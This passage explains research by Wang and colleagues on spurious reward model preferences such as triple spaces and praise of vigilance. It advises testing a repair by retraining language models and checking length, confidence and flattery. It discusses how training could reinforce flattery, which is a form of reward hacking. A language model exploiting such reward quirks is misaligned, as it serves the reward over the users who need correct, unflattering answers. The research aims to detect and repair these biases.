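They recommend testing a repair on answers from at least two language models, after using the repaired reward to train the models or to select among their answers. The test should track length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A developer who retests triple spaces after a repair learns only whether the reward model still favours them. It is better to repeat the whole search on answers from a language model trained with the repaired reward, because the attribute that replaces triple spaces may be one that nobody thought to test for.

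Some biases are not worth repairing. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn them, because its own answers are too unlike the edited ones. None of the sampled answers about politics had triple spaces, so training would rarely have a chance to reward that spacing. A third of the answers about conspiracy theories already praised vigilance. This praise has a smaller effect on the reward than triple spaces do, but training could reinforce it from the start.
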